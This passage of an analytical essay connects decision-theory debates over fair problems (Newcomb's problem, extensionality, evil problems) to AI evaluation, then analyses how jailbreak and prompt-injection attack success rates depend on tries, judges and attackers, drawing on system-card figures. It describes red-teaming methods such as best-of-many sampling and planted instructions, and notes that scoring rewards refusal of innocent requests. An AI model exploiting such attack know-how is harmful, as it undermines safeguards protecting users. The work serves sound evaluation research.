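| Off | One-third chance of the cheque: −$3,667 | Invoice certain: −$4,000 |

Eva would therefore buy the box whatever the light showed, even though buying it cannot change what is inside. She foresees this and pays $2,000 to avoid looking. She then takes the box for free, but after the $2,000 payment she loses $1,000 on average. Casey keeps the $2,000, looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Wells shows that each of them would make the same choices as before if the predictor were 99% reliable, and concludes that EDT is wrong.

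The opportunities look equal. The coin determines the box's contents before the predictor acts, so both players get the cheque half the time. The light also follows the same rule for both, because both end up taking the box for free and a perfect predictor expects this. The $2,000 gap between them equals the fee.

One objection is that Eva would do as well as Casey if she could commit herself in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells replies that Casey cannot commit herself either, so the inability to commit cannot explain why only Eva does badly.

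Ahmed's *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) denies that Wells has presented a decision problem in which the claim holds. Ahmed argues that Wells's story could describe four different problems, and that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in all of them, though the evidential agents typically have better opportunities. Ahmed also offers a case in which causal agents do worse than evidential agents when both have equal opportunities.

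*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) explains the complaint. When Eva decides whether to pay the fee, she expects to follow EDT later, while Casey expects to follow CDT. They have different evidence about what will happen next, so they do not face the same choice. A causal agent who expected to become evidential before seeing the light would also pay the fee.

Weatherson replies that the players in Newcomb's problem also have different expectations, since the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer expects a full one. If different expectations make Wells's comparison unfair, they make the original argument from riches unfair too. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the original argument, but both comparisons could still be unfair.

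Ahmed's complaint matters less if the aim is to compare whole policies. Eva's policy includes what she would do after seeing the light, and the game gives her a box no worse than Casey's. She pays the fee to protect herself from her own later behaviour.

### Losing money on a choice both agents make

Weatherson offers another game, designed to avoid Ahmed's complaint. A fair coin lands, and a player called Chooser sees the result and announces "Up" or "Down". Demon, who has reliably predicted Chooser's plan for both results, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. Chooser's payoffs are:

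| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Every plausible theory recommends Up on heads. If Chooser also plans to say Up on tails, the announcement reveals nothing, so Demon guesses at random and Chooser gets an average of 34 on tails. If Chooser plans to say Down on tails, Demon guesses correctly and Chooser gets 44. An evidential agent therefore says Down on tails. Several versions of CDT disagree about such cases. Weatherson contrasts the evidential agent with one who follows the version Gallow defends elsewhere and says Up on tails.

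The evidential agent averages 42 and the causal agent 127. On tails, the only result where they act differently, the evidential agent does better, with 44 against 34. On heads both say Up, but the evidential agent gets 40 and the causal agent averages 220. The evidential agent gets less on heads because it would have given a different answer on tails, so Demon can work out from its answer that the coin landed heads.

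Weatherson then replaces the payoff of 400 with a variable, x. The evidential agent still averages 42, while the causal agent averages (108 + x)/4, so the causal agent does better on average only when x is above 60. Yet as long as x is positive, its size doesn't affect what either agent does. Weatherson concludes that arguments from riches prove too much, because they can favour either theory depending on a payoff that is irrelevant to the choice the theories disagree about.

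The opportunities in this game are unequal because Demon is better informed when playing against the evidential agent. That agent could raise the opportunity defence, but an evidentialist who rejects the defence in Newcomb's problem cannot consistently use it here.

### Deciding what to hold fixed

In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post with the same title as Lewis's paper, Schwarz argues that the two sides disagree about when two people face the same choice. He imagines a dinner at which known supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu and known supporters of EDT choose between rotten meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but that isn't evidence for either theory.

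Schwarz would hold fixed everything relevant outside the agent's control, including the contents of the opaque box, in which case two-boxers do better. He describes Ahmed as holding fixed only the agent's information, which favors one-boxers. Schwarz admits that neither side can justify its method without assuming its conclusion.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats the question as one of experimental design. One experiment on Newcomb's problem varies the agent's *act* and holds fixed everything the act does not cause, including the contents of the box. Two-boxing then earns $1,000 more than one-boxing. Another experiment varies the agent's *decision theory* and lets the predictor respond, in which case theories that recommend one-boxing earn far more.

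Greene favours varying the decision theory, because it would be odd if being rational left someone worse off than others with the same abilities, beliefs and luck. This does not vindicate evidential decision theory (EDT). If both boxes are transparent, evidential and causal agents take both, so the predictor leaves both kinds of agent poor. Greene wants a theory whose followers do well in both versions of the problem.

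Greene's approach also does not give credit for every correlation. In a standard example, a medical condition causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, but changing a person's act or decision theory would not change whether they have the condition, so giving up smoking shows no benefit in Greene's experiment.

Even so, an evaluator who judges theories by success has to decide which problems to include and how to weight them. Weatherson's x shows how much can depend on a detail of one problem. In *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, Caspar Oesterheld says there is no agreed way to measure which theory does better even on a single problem. He thinks settling on a metric is probably as hard as settling on a theory, because each plausible metric corresponds fairly directly to a plausible theory. In Gallow's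 version of Newcomb's problem, for example, comparing results within a column favours CDT, while comparing each player's own results favours EDT.

### Deployment and skill

These philosophers are debating rational choice, not software testing, but their arguments suggest a rule for evaluators. A developer choosing what to deploy should count the good treatment a policy earns, while an evaluator measuring skill should hold that treatment fixed.

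The deployment decision is easier than Newcomb's problem because the developer chooses a policy before users and attackers respond to it. Schwarz says everyone agrees that people who could choose how to reason *before* the prediction should choose to reason like one-boxers. Similarly, if a chatbot's manner leads users to explain their problems clearly, those users get better answers, and it doesn't matter to them that a rival would have done even better with the same explanations.

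A researcher who wants to know which chatbot is better at solving problems should give both chatbots the same user-written explanations. If the results depend on which chatbot's users wrote them, the researcher should report the results for both sets.

The rule covers only treatment that the *policy* earns. If a company sells one assistant to experts and another to beginners, the experts' clearer requests are like the million for blue-eyed players, because any assistant sold to them would receive such requests. An evaluator cannot distinguish this advantage from an earned one using usage records alone. Similarly, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) says that observing what similar agents chose and received is enough to apply EDT, but CDT requires data from interventions. The evaluator can find out what treatment each policy earns by assigning the assistants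 to users at random. To measure skill, the evaluator must also control what the users ask.

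## When does a test judge what a system does and not which system it is?

A system can receive good treatment because of its policy, or because of its name, maker or code. Decision theorists have tried to define the difference so that they could dismiss problems rigged in favour of one theory without also dismissing every problem that involves a predictor.

*Functional Decision Theory* calls a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs about it are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, not on the reasoning behind that behaviour. Yudkowsky's example of an unfair problem involves an agent who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. This agent does badly at most things, but it is easy to invent a problem at which it excels. Suppose a sponsor pays $10 to anyone who presses a blue button instead of a red one because "blue" comes first in the alphabet,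 and nothing to anyone who presses blue for another reason, such as wanting the money. This problem is unfair because two agents can press the same button and get different amounts. It would be fair if the sponsor paid $10 to everyone who pressed blue, whatever their reason.

### Acts, policies and identities

"How the agent behaves" could mean what it does or what it would do. A payoff can depend on the action an agent takes, on its whole policy, or on its code or identity.

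A vending machine responds to the button the customer presses, and it doesn't matter what they would have pressed if the crisps had sold out. Causal decision theory (CDT) always finds the best choice in such problems if the agent knows how the machine works.

A blackmailer's decision to make a threat depends on the target's policy for responding to it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a researcher who can release a computer virus that will cost a trading program $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The virus would also cost the researcher $150 million, so the researcher releases it only if the program is sure to pay. A program that would pay therefore loses $100 million, while one that would refuse loses nothing. Because the second program never has to refuse, a log of its actions wouldn't show why it did better.

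In another of their cases, the program faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the program perfectly may send a message asking for $100 million. The researcher sends it if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program would refuse. The message explains this rule.

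| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | Gets the message and pays $100 million | Gets no message and loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if asked | Gets no message and loses nothing | Gets the message, refuses and loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

An evaluator who looked only at programs that had received the message would find that payers lost $100 million and refusers lost $150 million. Paying would look better, even though it is a much worse policy. According to Soares and Fallenstein, evidential decision theory (EDT) makes this mistake because it treats paying as evidence that there is no scandal.

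A blackmailer who responds only to an agent's policy doesn't care what produces it. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that a designer could give an agent that follows causal decision theory a vengeful streak, so that it would rather suffer than give in. Blackmailers would leave this agent alone for the same reason they leave alone an agent with an unusual decision theory.

A payoff depends on identity if, for example, a predictor leaves a box empty for anyone who follows a certain decision theory, whatever that person would choose. In a borderline case from Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor also leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who would decide by tossing a coin. This penalizes a policy if policies include probabilities, because a coin-tosser takes one box only half the time. Otherwise, it seems to penalize a method of choosing. Policies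 have to include probabilities for AI systems that can answer the same prompt differently each time.

### Extensionality

Benja Fallenstein turned this idea of fairness into a mathematical condition called *extensionality*. The decision problem is a program with an empty slot, and the agent is another program that fills the slot. The problem can run the agent to find out what it does. The agent can't run the problem, because the problem would run the agent again and the process would never end. But the agent can read the problem's code and try to prove things about it. A problem P is extensional if, for any two agents a and b,

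(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

If two agents choose the same action (the left side), P must give them the same outcome (the right side). Each agent here makes a single choice, so its action is its whole policy. For agents that could face many situations, the corresponding condition is that two agents get the same outcome if they would choose the same action in every situation.

Newcomb's problem is extensional, meaning that it judges only what the agent does, if the predictor works by running the agent. The test runs the agent once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and again to see which boxes the agent takes, and both times it uses only the agent's answer.

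The condition must hold for every agent that could face the problem, so past results can't establish it. In an example of Yudkowsky's, vaccine B makes people with one genotype sick for a month and people with another sick for a day, but by coincidence nobody with the second genotype has ever taken it. Everyone who has taken B was therefore sick for a month, while everyone who has taken vaccine A was sick for a week, so the outcome seems to depend only on the choice. To find out whether a problem is extensional, one has to know how it produces its outcomes.

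### A fair problem that one agent must lose

Extensionality does not give every agent a chance of first prize. A contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as drnickbone showed this with what Fallenstein calls an "evil" problem, which works as follows:

1. Its author picks a decision theory as the victim.
2. The problem computes which action the victim would choose in this same problem.
3. It compares the player's action with the victim's.
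4. It gives second prize to a player who does the same as the victim and first prize to a player who does anything else.

A theorem of provability logic, the study of what a set of axioms can prove about its own proofs, guarantees that the second step has exactly one answer, even though it looks circular. Suppose the answer is that the victim presses blue. The problem then gives second prize for blue and first prize for red. Any two agents that press the same button get the same prize, so the problem is extensional. An agent that presses red without thinking wins first prize. The victim can't win it by being the kind of agent that presses red, because first prize would then go to blue.

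Anyone can do this to any decision theory, so no decision theory gets the best available result on every fair problem.

The victim can still do worse than other agents if it chooses at random. In another of drnickbone's problems, a predictor simulates the victim many times and puts $1 million in whichever of ten boxes the victim is least likely to take, or in the lowest-numbered of these if several tie. The victim's best chance of winning is 10%, which it gets by choosing all the boxes equally often. The money is then in box 1, so any other agent that can work this out takes box 1 and wins every time. With a thousand boxes, the victim's best chance would be 0.1%.

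*Functional Decision Theory* considers a similar problem in a footnote, where anyone who acts like a copy of an agent called Fiona is punished. Yudkowsky and Soares call this intuitively unfair to Fiona, and suggest comparing her result with her rival Carl's result on a problem that punishes anyone who acts like Carl. This own-situation comparison would end in a tie, because each agent always loses on the problem aimed at it. Policies A and B tied in the same way in the first section's example, each failing every item on the test built from its own failures. Such a comparison removes the bias but doesn't show which agent is better. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they know of no general way to turn a problem aimed at one theory into the equivalent problem aimed at another.

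### What an updateless agent can guarantee

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) picks the policy that would have been best before the agent observed anything, and follows it. Fallenstein studied a simple version that searches for proofs. The agent starts with the best outcome and looks for an action it can prove would lead to that outcome. If it finds none, it tries the second-best outcome, and so on. It takes the first action it finds a proof for, or a default action if it finds no proof for any outcome.

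The agent's proofs start from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Fallenstein proved that for every *provably* extensional problem, adding certain true axioms to Peano arithmetic makes this agent choose optimally. The proof relies on each action in an extensional problem having one outcome. If the added axioms list these outcomes, the agent can prove what each action leads to. In the evil problem above, it would learn that red wins first prize, and press red.

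This is consistent with the evil problem because that problem was built against the original agent, and adding axioms creates a new one. Someone could build another evil problem against the new agent. For each fair problem, some version of UDT does as well as possible, but no single version does so on all of them.

Axioms that list the payoffs are close to an answer key, so we learn little from the result about how UDT compares with other theories. Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version, and *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves it. On any provably extensional problem, UDT does at least as well as a rival decision theory if UDT's axioms can prove what the rival chooses and what the rival gets. For example, if the rival presses red and gets $50, UDT can prove that it would also get $50 by pressing red, because the problem is extensional. UDT searches from the best outcome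 downwards, so it either presses red or has already found something at least as good.

A later simplification replaces the tailored axioms with a single axiom stating that arithmetic is consistent. How strong a form of this axiom is needed depends on the problem and the rival.

Christiano also objected to treating evil problems as a serious defeat. To win one by reasoning, an agent must work out what the victim would do, so it has to compute for longer than the victim. UDT with ten years to think losing to CDT with eleven shouldn't be surprising. On this view, the winner knows something the victim doesn't, but isn't wiser. An agent that always presses red wins without computing anything, but only because it is lucky or its designer did the computing.

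An agent that is told what its rival chooses can still earn less than the rival. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box if UDT would take only that box after being told that a causal agent takes both. UDT takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while the causal agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. The stronger theorem doesn't apply because it also requires UDT to have a true axiom about what its rival gets, and no such axiom exists. If UDT could prove that the rival's box was full, it would take both boxes itself, and the predictor would have left the box empty.

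### Predicting an agent without running it

The guarantees above apply to problems that run the agent. Many predictors instead study an agent and draw conclusions about it, and the guarantees don't extend to them. Two problems are enough to show this:

- In the blue problem, the agent gets a good outcome if Peano arithmetic can prove that it presses blue, and a bad one otherwise.
- In the red problem, it gets a good outcome if Peano arithmetic can prove that it presses red, and a bad one otherwise.

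An agent that always presses blue succeeds at the blue problem, and one that always presses red succeeds at the red problem. But no agent that learns about its problem only by searching for proofs can succeed at both. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it could prove anything, so the agent would find every proof it searched for and press the same button in both problems. Peano arithmetic can prove this about the agent. If it could also prove that the agent presses blue in one problem and red in the other, it would prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem unless Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

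Neither problem is extensional. In the blue problem, two agents might both press blue, but if this is provable in arithmetic for only one of them, only that one gets the good outcome. The payoff therefore depends partly on how easily the predictor can establish what the agent will do.

A better predictor removes the difficulty in this case. The discussion of *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers predictors that use stronger axioms than Peano arithmetic. An agent can then succeed at both problems by pressing one button if its own proof search succeeds and the other if it fails. Such a predictor can prove that a search will fail in cases where Peano arithmetic can't.

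### Disputes over the definition

Functional decision theory (FDT) tells agents to ask which output of their own decision procedure would have the best results, so they imagine a good predictor's forecast changing along with their choice. Yudkowsky and Soares say they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. Schwarz replies that whether FDT loses depends on how one reads the fairness condition that "the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour". A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the payoff also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the player can't affect. An evidential theorist can take "depends" to mean correlation, and evidential decision theory will then often beat FDT. Schwarz thinks the reading on which FDT wins was tailored to FDT.

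He also describes a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents stayed childless in this situation, he would probably never have been born, so if he follows FDT, he has children. A causal agent with the same father stays childless and has a much better life.

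Schwarz would judge a theory by its results over a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. This is a same-situation comparison, and he thinks selfish causal agents generally do best in it. *Functional Decision Theory* includes a blackmail case in which paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. Someone who has already been threatened does better by paying. But a policy of refusing does better overall if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens refusers less than 0.1% of the time, since refusers then lose less than $1,000 on average. Schwarz admits he can't prove his test is the right one. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* says that the philosopher Will MacAskill also thinks some of FDT's recommendations are decisive evidence against it, and that the debate has reached an impasse.

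Some participants on LessWrong doubt that a class of fair problems is worth defining. They would rather find the theory that does best on the problems that people and AI systems will actually meet, weighted by how often they will meet them. If one theory does better on some kinds of problem and a second does better on the rest, a designer could build an agent that identifies the kind of problem and uses the theory that suits it. Defenders of fair classes reply that studying them has led to useful theories, and that hypothetical unfair problems reveal little because anyone can invent one to favour any theory.

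The definition can also exclude ordinary encounters. Suppose two players can share $10 if they agree on a split, and otherwise get nothing. One player is a rock with "$9" painted on it. A sensible opponent accepts the remaining $1, because refusing won't change the rock. Then suppose an agent commits to demanding $9 because it has seen how well the rock does. Some opponents would refuse often enough that the agent averages slightly less than $5. The rock and the agent make the same demand but get different amounts, so a game against such an opponent isn't a fair problem. Yet people often care why someone makes a demand. Defenders answer that no AI developer can choose to build the equivalent of a natural rock, because opponents would respond to the developer's reasons for building it.

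### The three levels in AI tests

None of these arguments was about AI benchmarks, so applying the three levels to benchmarks is an extension of the theory, not one of its results.

| What the score depends on | Example | Two systems that behave identically |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to items chosen in advance | A fixed test | Get the same score, apart from chance |
| The whole policy | Testers who adapt but see only outputs | Face the same mix of situations and get the same score, apart from chance |
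| Name, weights or maker | Testers who know which system they have or can inspect it | Can face different situations and get different scores |

A tester who sees only a system's outputs can satisfy the policy-level definition, as the participants in Jahani and colleagues' study did. The definition still holds if testers guess which system it is from its style or from a name it gives in its answers, because another system that behaved identically would prompt the same guess.

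The testers must also start with the same knowledge each time. Someone who has spent a week attacking one system will be better prepared for another that behaves the same way. A system's "output" must also include everything the testers can observe. For example, two chess programs could choose the same moves even if one needed longer than the age of the universe to find most of them. If testers can see response times, the evaluator should either count delay as part of the policy or hide it.

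Suppose two systems give identical answers to every input but have different weights, and an attacker uses the weights to guide the search for failures. The attacker might succeed on 60% of goals against one system and 20% against the other. Every input that works against one also works against the other, so the systems would tie if both were run on all the inputs. Their policies are equally safe, and the gap between 60% and 20% measures how easily this attacker can find failures in each system.

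That gap can still matter to a developer deciding whether to publish a system's weights, because real attackers would then have them too. It is a reason to prefer one release over another, but it isn't evidence that one system behaves better.

A name can have a similar effect. In the *False Floors* experiment, the informed attacker could look up a known system's earlier results. A new system with the same policy would have had none, so it might have faced a weaker attack. Evaluators can check for such effects by giving testers the same system twice under different names. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the names, the order of testing or something else outside the policy.

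Some evaluators may want to inspect a system's internals to predict what it would do in situations they can't test. Like the predictors that reward provable behaviour, they could score one system higher than an equally well-behaved one because it is easier to understand. This is reasonable if they want assurance as well as good behaviour, but the score then measures both.

A test can satisfy the policy-level definition and still be biased against one system. If a benchmark's builder keeps only the items that one model gets wrong, the benchmark resembles an evil problem. It is still extensional, because any model that gave the same answers as that one would get the same low score.

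## What does an attack success rate measure, and when can two be compared?

Even testers who respond only to a system's behaviour have to decide what counts as a success and how many tries to allow, and these choices can change which system scores better. The usual score is the *attack success rate*, the share of an attacker's goals that a judge counts as achieved. A goal might be to get a chatbot to help create a phishing website, and the judge may be a person, a simple rule or another language model. The rate usually counts goals rather than individual attacks, so an attacker who fails 99 times and then succeeds can score 100% on that goal.

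Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates with the results of a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Those figures describe only the patients in the trial. To conclude that the drug is better, doctors must infer how other patients would fare and decide whether survival is the right thing to compare. Nobody would accept comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on the other, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that AI researchers often make comparisons of this kind.

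### The quantity behind the score

The *estimand* is the underlying quantity that a reported score is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues define it with a *probabilistic threat model*, which has three parts:

- a success criterion, s, which settles whether an output really counts as a failure of the system
- a distribution of goals, D, which describes the harmful requests of interest and how common each one is
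- conditions, C, which cover what the attacker knows, can change and can spend

An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack under conditions C achieves a goal drawn from D, where s is the criterion for success. If the attacker gets several tries, the definition also needs a rule for combining them into one result per goal. Researchers usually can't apply s directly, so they use a judge, J, instead. They also replace D with a finite list of requests.

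Two attack success rates can be compared if they meet two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means that comparing the two estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate, would support the conclusion. *Measurement validity* means that each rate is a good estimate of its estimand. A larger sample reduces chance variation but does not ensure that either requirement is met.

Two attack success rates can be comparable even if they come from different tests. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where English and French need different tests under one definition. Similarly, a comparison that tests each system in its own situation can use different attacks on each if it estimates the chance that an attacker with certain knowledge and resources succeeds. The attackers must then be equally strong.

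Comparing attack success rates between types of harm is often incoherent. If attacks succeed more often on requests for adult content than on requests about crime, the adult-content requests may have been easier. The comparison makes more sense if both sets of requests match what users ask, because it then shows which kind of request the system handles worse in ordinary use.

### Counting the best of many tries

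In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested their own attack method and an established one on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, and reported success rates of 0.89 for theirs and 0.31 for the established one. Their method produced 392 outputs for each goal, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. The established method produced a single final output for each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues found that picking outputs with the judge itself would have raised the 0.89 only modestly, so that figure is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 outputs succeeds.

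If each output independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K outputs is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each output has only a 1% chance of success, 392 outputs give a 98% chance of at least one success. The new method may still be better, but these figures don't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring the older method on the best of 392 tries too.

They also tested repetition without any attack method. They drew 50 outputs from Llama 2 7B Chat for each of 160 unaltered requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, and at least one output succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% with one output per unaltered request. The best of their 17 attack methods reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is only approximate. Even so,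 anyone who reports a best-of-50 rate for a new attack should show that it beats 50 repetitions of the unaltered request.

### How the number of tries reverses a ranking

Suppose system C always fails on 10% of goals and never on the rest. System D has a 0.02 probability of failing on each try at any goal, independently of its other tries.

| Tries per goal | C fails on | D fails on | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
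| 1 | 10% of goals | 2% of goals | D |
| 5 | 10% | 9.6% | D |
| 6 | 10% | 11.4% | C |
| 100 | 10% | 86.7% | C |

The number of tries alone causes this rank reversal. The share of *tries* that succeed is 10% for C and 2% for D, however many tries the attacker makes.

The right count depends on the threat. If thousands of people each make one attempt, C will fail five times as often as D. If one attacker has a particular goal and can keep trying unnoticed, C is safer for nine goals out of ten, while D will almost certainly fail eventually.

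Real systems usually fall between C and D, with some goals harder to achieve than others. The K-try rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K over all goals. For a given average p, this rate is highest when every goal has the same chance of success, as with D, and lowest when some goals always succeed and the rest never do, as with C. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in Llama 2. The success rate for a single output stayed near 0.2 under most of the sampling settings they tried, but the best-of-49 rate varied widely and was higher under settings that gave more goals a small chance of success.

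Figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, show the same unevenness. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. If every try at every goal had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have achieved practically every goal within 200 tries. Some goals must have been far harder than others, or the tries were far from independent.

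Another measure is the best single attack's success rate, which is the highest rate any one attack achieves across all the goals. Suppose ten attacks each succeed on a different tenth of the goals. The rate is 100% if a goal counts when any attack succeeds on it, but 10% for the best single attack. Researchers have used the name "Top-1" for both. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that many papers define their rates ambiguously and that the published code often omits the calculation. A reader can't convert one kind of rate into another without the result of every try.

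### When the goals aren't harmful

A clearly defined rate can still measure the wrong thing. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests in Chu and colleagues' list are innocent, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the list's ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. They concluded that answering would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and that the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence that a system is unsafe, and a system that refuses innocent questions will look safer than one that answers them.

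The 83% result for plain repetition comes from the same list, so part of that figure may reflect requests that no system needed to refuse. This matters less for the comparison with the 17 attack methods, because Chu and colleagues tested those on the same requests.

### How judge errors create a gap

Let α be the true success rate of attacks on a system. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. With one try per goal, real successes contribute TPR × α to the reported rate, and failed attacks contribute FPR × (1 − α). The expected reported rate is therefore

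TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each system, yet the reported rates average 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. These numbers determine the judge's error rates:

| Per 1,000 attacks | System reported at 0.46 | System reported at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge counts | 380 of 500 (TPR 0.76) | 450 of 500 (TPR 0.90) |
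| Failed attacks that the judge counts | 80 of 500 (FPR 0.16) | 150 of 500 (FPR 0.30) |
| Reported successes | 460 | 600 |

The judge makes 200 mistakes on each system, but they are mostly missed successes on one and mostly false alarms on the other. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that the measured attack success rate is too low for the first system and too high for the second.

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both systems, the expected gap between their reported rates is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same as long as the judge is more likely to mark a real success as successful than a failed attack. If the error rates differ between systems, the order can change. An evaluator who knows the error rates can recover each system's true rate by subtracting its FPR from its reported rate and dividing by its TPR − FPR. This gives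 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 for both systems above. Estimating the error rates requires checking a sample of each system's outputs, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If a judge catches every real success but also counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, systems with true rates of 0.1% and 0.5% would appear to have rates of about 1.1% and 1.5%, so a fivefold difference would look small. Repeated tries make this worse, because one false alarm is enough to count a goal as achieved. If the judge's errors are independent, a system that resists every attack would appear to fail on 63% of goals within 100 tries.

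Judges treat systems differently in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, an error that was rare with other models. Judges in the same study also disagreed about which of two models was easier to attack. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge put it at 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

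### What two system cards report

Developers publish attack results in *system cards*, which describe how they tested a new model. The figures below come from two cards published in early September 2026, Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic has since released a newer model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The figures concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in something that an AI agent reads. Gray Swan, which appears in the table, is a company that runs public attack competitions.

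| System and test | Attacks | What the figure counts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,804 from public competitions | Any success within 15 tries | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,810 from public competitions | Any success within 15 tries | 8.5% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | Automated attacker trained against earlier Claude models | Share of tries, with 200 per scenario | 9.26% |
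| Fable 5.1, coding | The same attacker | Scenarios with any success in 200 tries | 31 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, web browsing | Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | Share of tries, with 10 per scenario | 2.64% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's internal test | OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red | Share of queries | 0.21% |

OpenAI reports the last result as the defender's success rate, 99.79%. Converting it to an attack success rate expresses it in the same terms as Anthropic's 9.26% for coding, but the attackers and tasks differ, so the two figures don't show which system is more robust. VentureBeat made the same point about the companies' spring 2026 cards, in which OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on one kind of tool and Anthropic reported a 31.5% success rate for attackers who adapted to its model in a web browser.

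The judges differ too. In Anthropic's browser test, a program checks whether the planted instruction took effect. This avoids some of the errors of a language-model judge, but works only for effects that a program can detect. In OpenAI's tests of adaptive attackers who seek harmful help over several turns, the score depends on whether a response could meaningfully assist with harm, which is harder to judge. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving such help in all n tries. Subtracting this score from 100% gives the equivalent of a best-of-K count, the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded at least once.

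Comparisons within one card are easier because the company can use the same attacker, tasks and number of tries for each model, but they still depend on what the company counts as the system. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cybersecurity risk, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% rate is therefore a poor measure of the new model on its own. It also doesn't apply to many of Anthropic's products, which add a safeguard that checks what the agent reads for planted instructions. With that safeguard on, the rate was 2.05%.

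The same coding attacker succeeded on 2.68% of tries against Claude Opus 5, a lower rate than against Fable 5.1. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. It reversed the order, succeeding on 56.87% of tries against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5. All the successes against Fable 5.1 again came through Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of the requests. The order also reversed with the extra safeguard on, where the stronger attacker raised the success rate from 2.05% to 12.80% against Fable 5.1 and from 0.39% to 18.21% against Opus 5. Which of the two models is more robust therefore depends on how strong the attacker is.

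Anthropic's rankings also depend on whether tries or scenarios are counted. With the extra safeguard on, the stronger attacker succeeded on a smaller share of tries against Fable 5.1 (12.80%) than against Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning (15.76%). But it broke Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios and Sonnet 5 in 35, a difference too small to rank them by. When the attacker succeeds in nearly every scenario within 200 tries, the scenario count can't distinguish between the systems.

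One comparison in OpenAI's card favours the new model because of how the prompts were made. OpenAI used attacker models to produce a fixed set of prompts against its past models, then reported how often GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors refused them. OpenAI says the older models' lower scores are expected for this reason. The set is useful for checking that old weaknesses are gone, but the gap in refusal rates exaggerates how much safer the new model is against new attacks.

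The two companies' results are most comparable on the Gray Swan benchmark, where the attack success rate is 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In both cases, the same outside company tested coding, computer use and other tools, allowed 15 tries, and used attacks from the first half of 2026. If the two sets of attacks are otherwise the same, the six-attack difference between them is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

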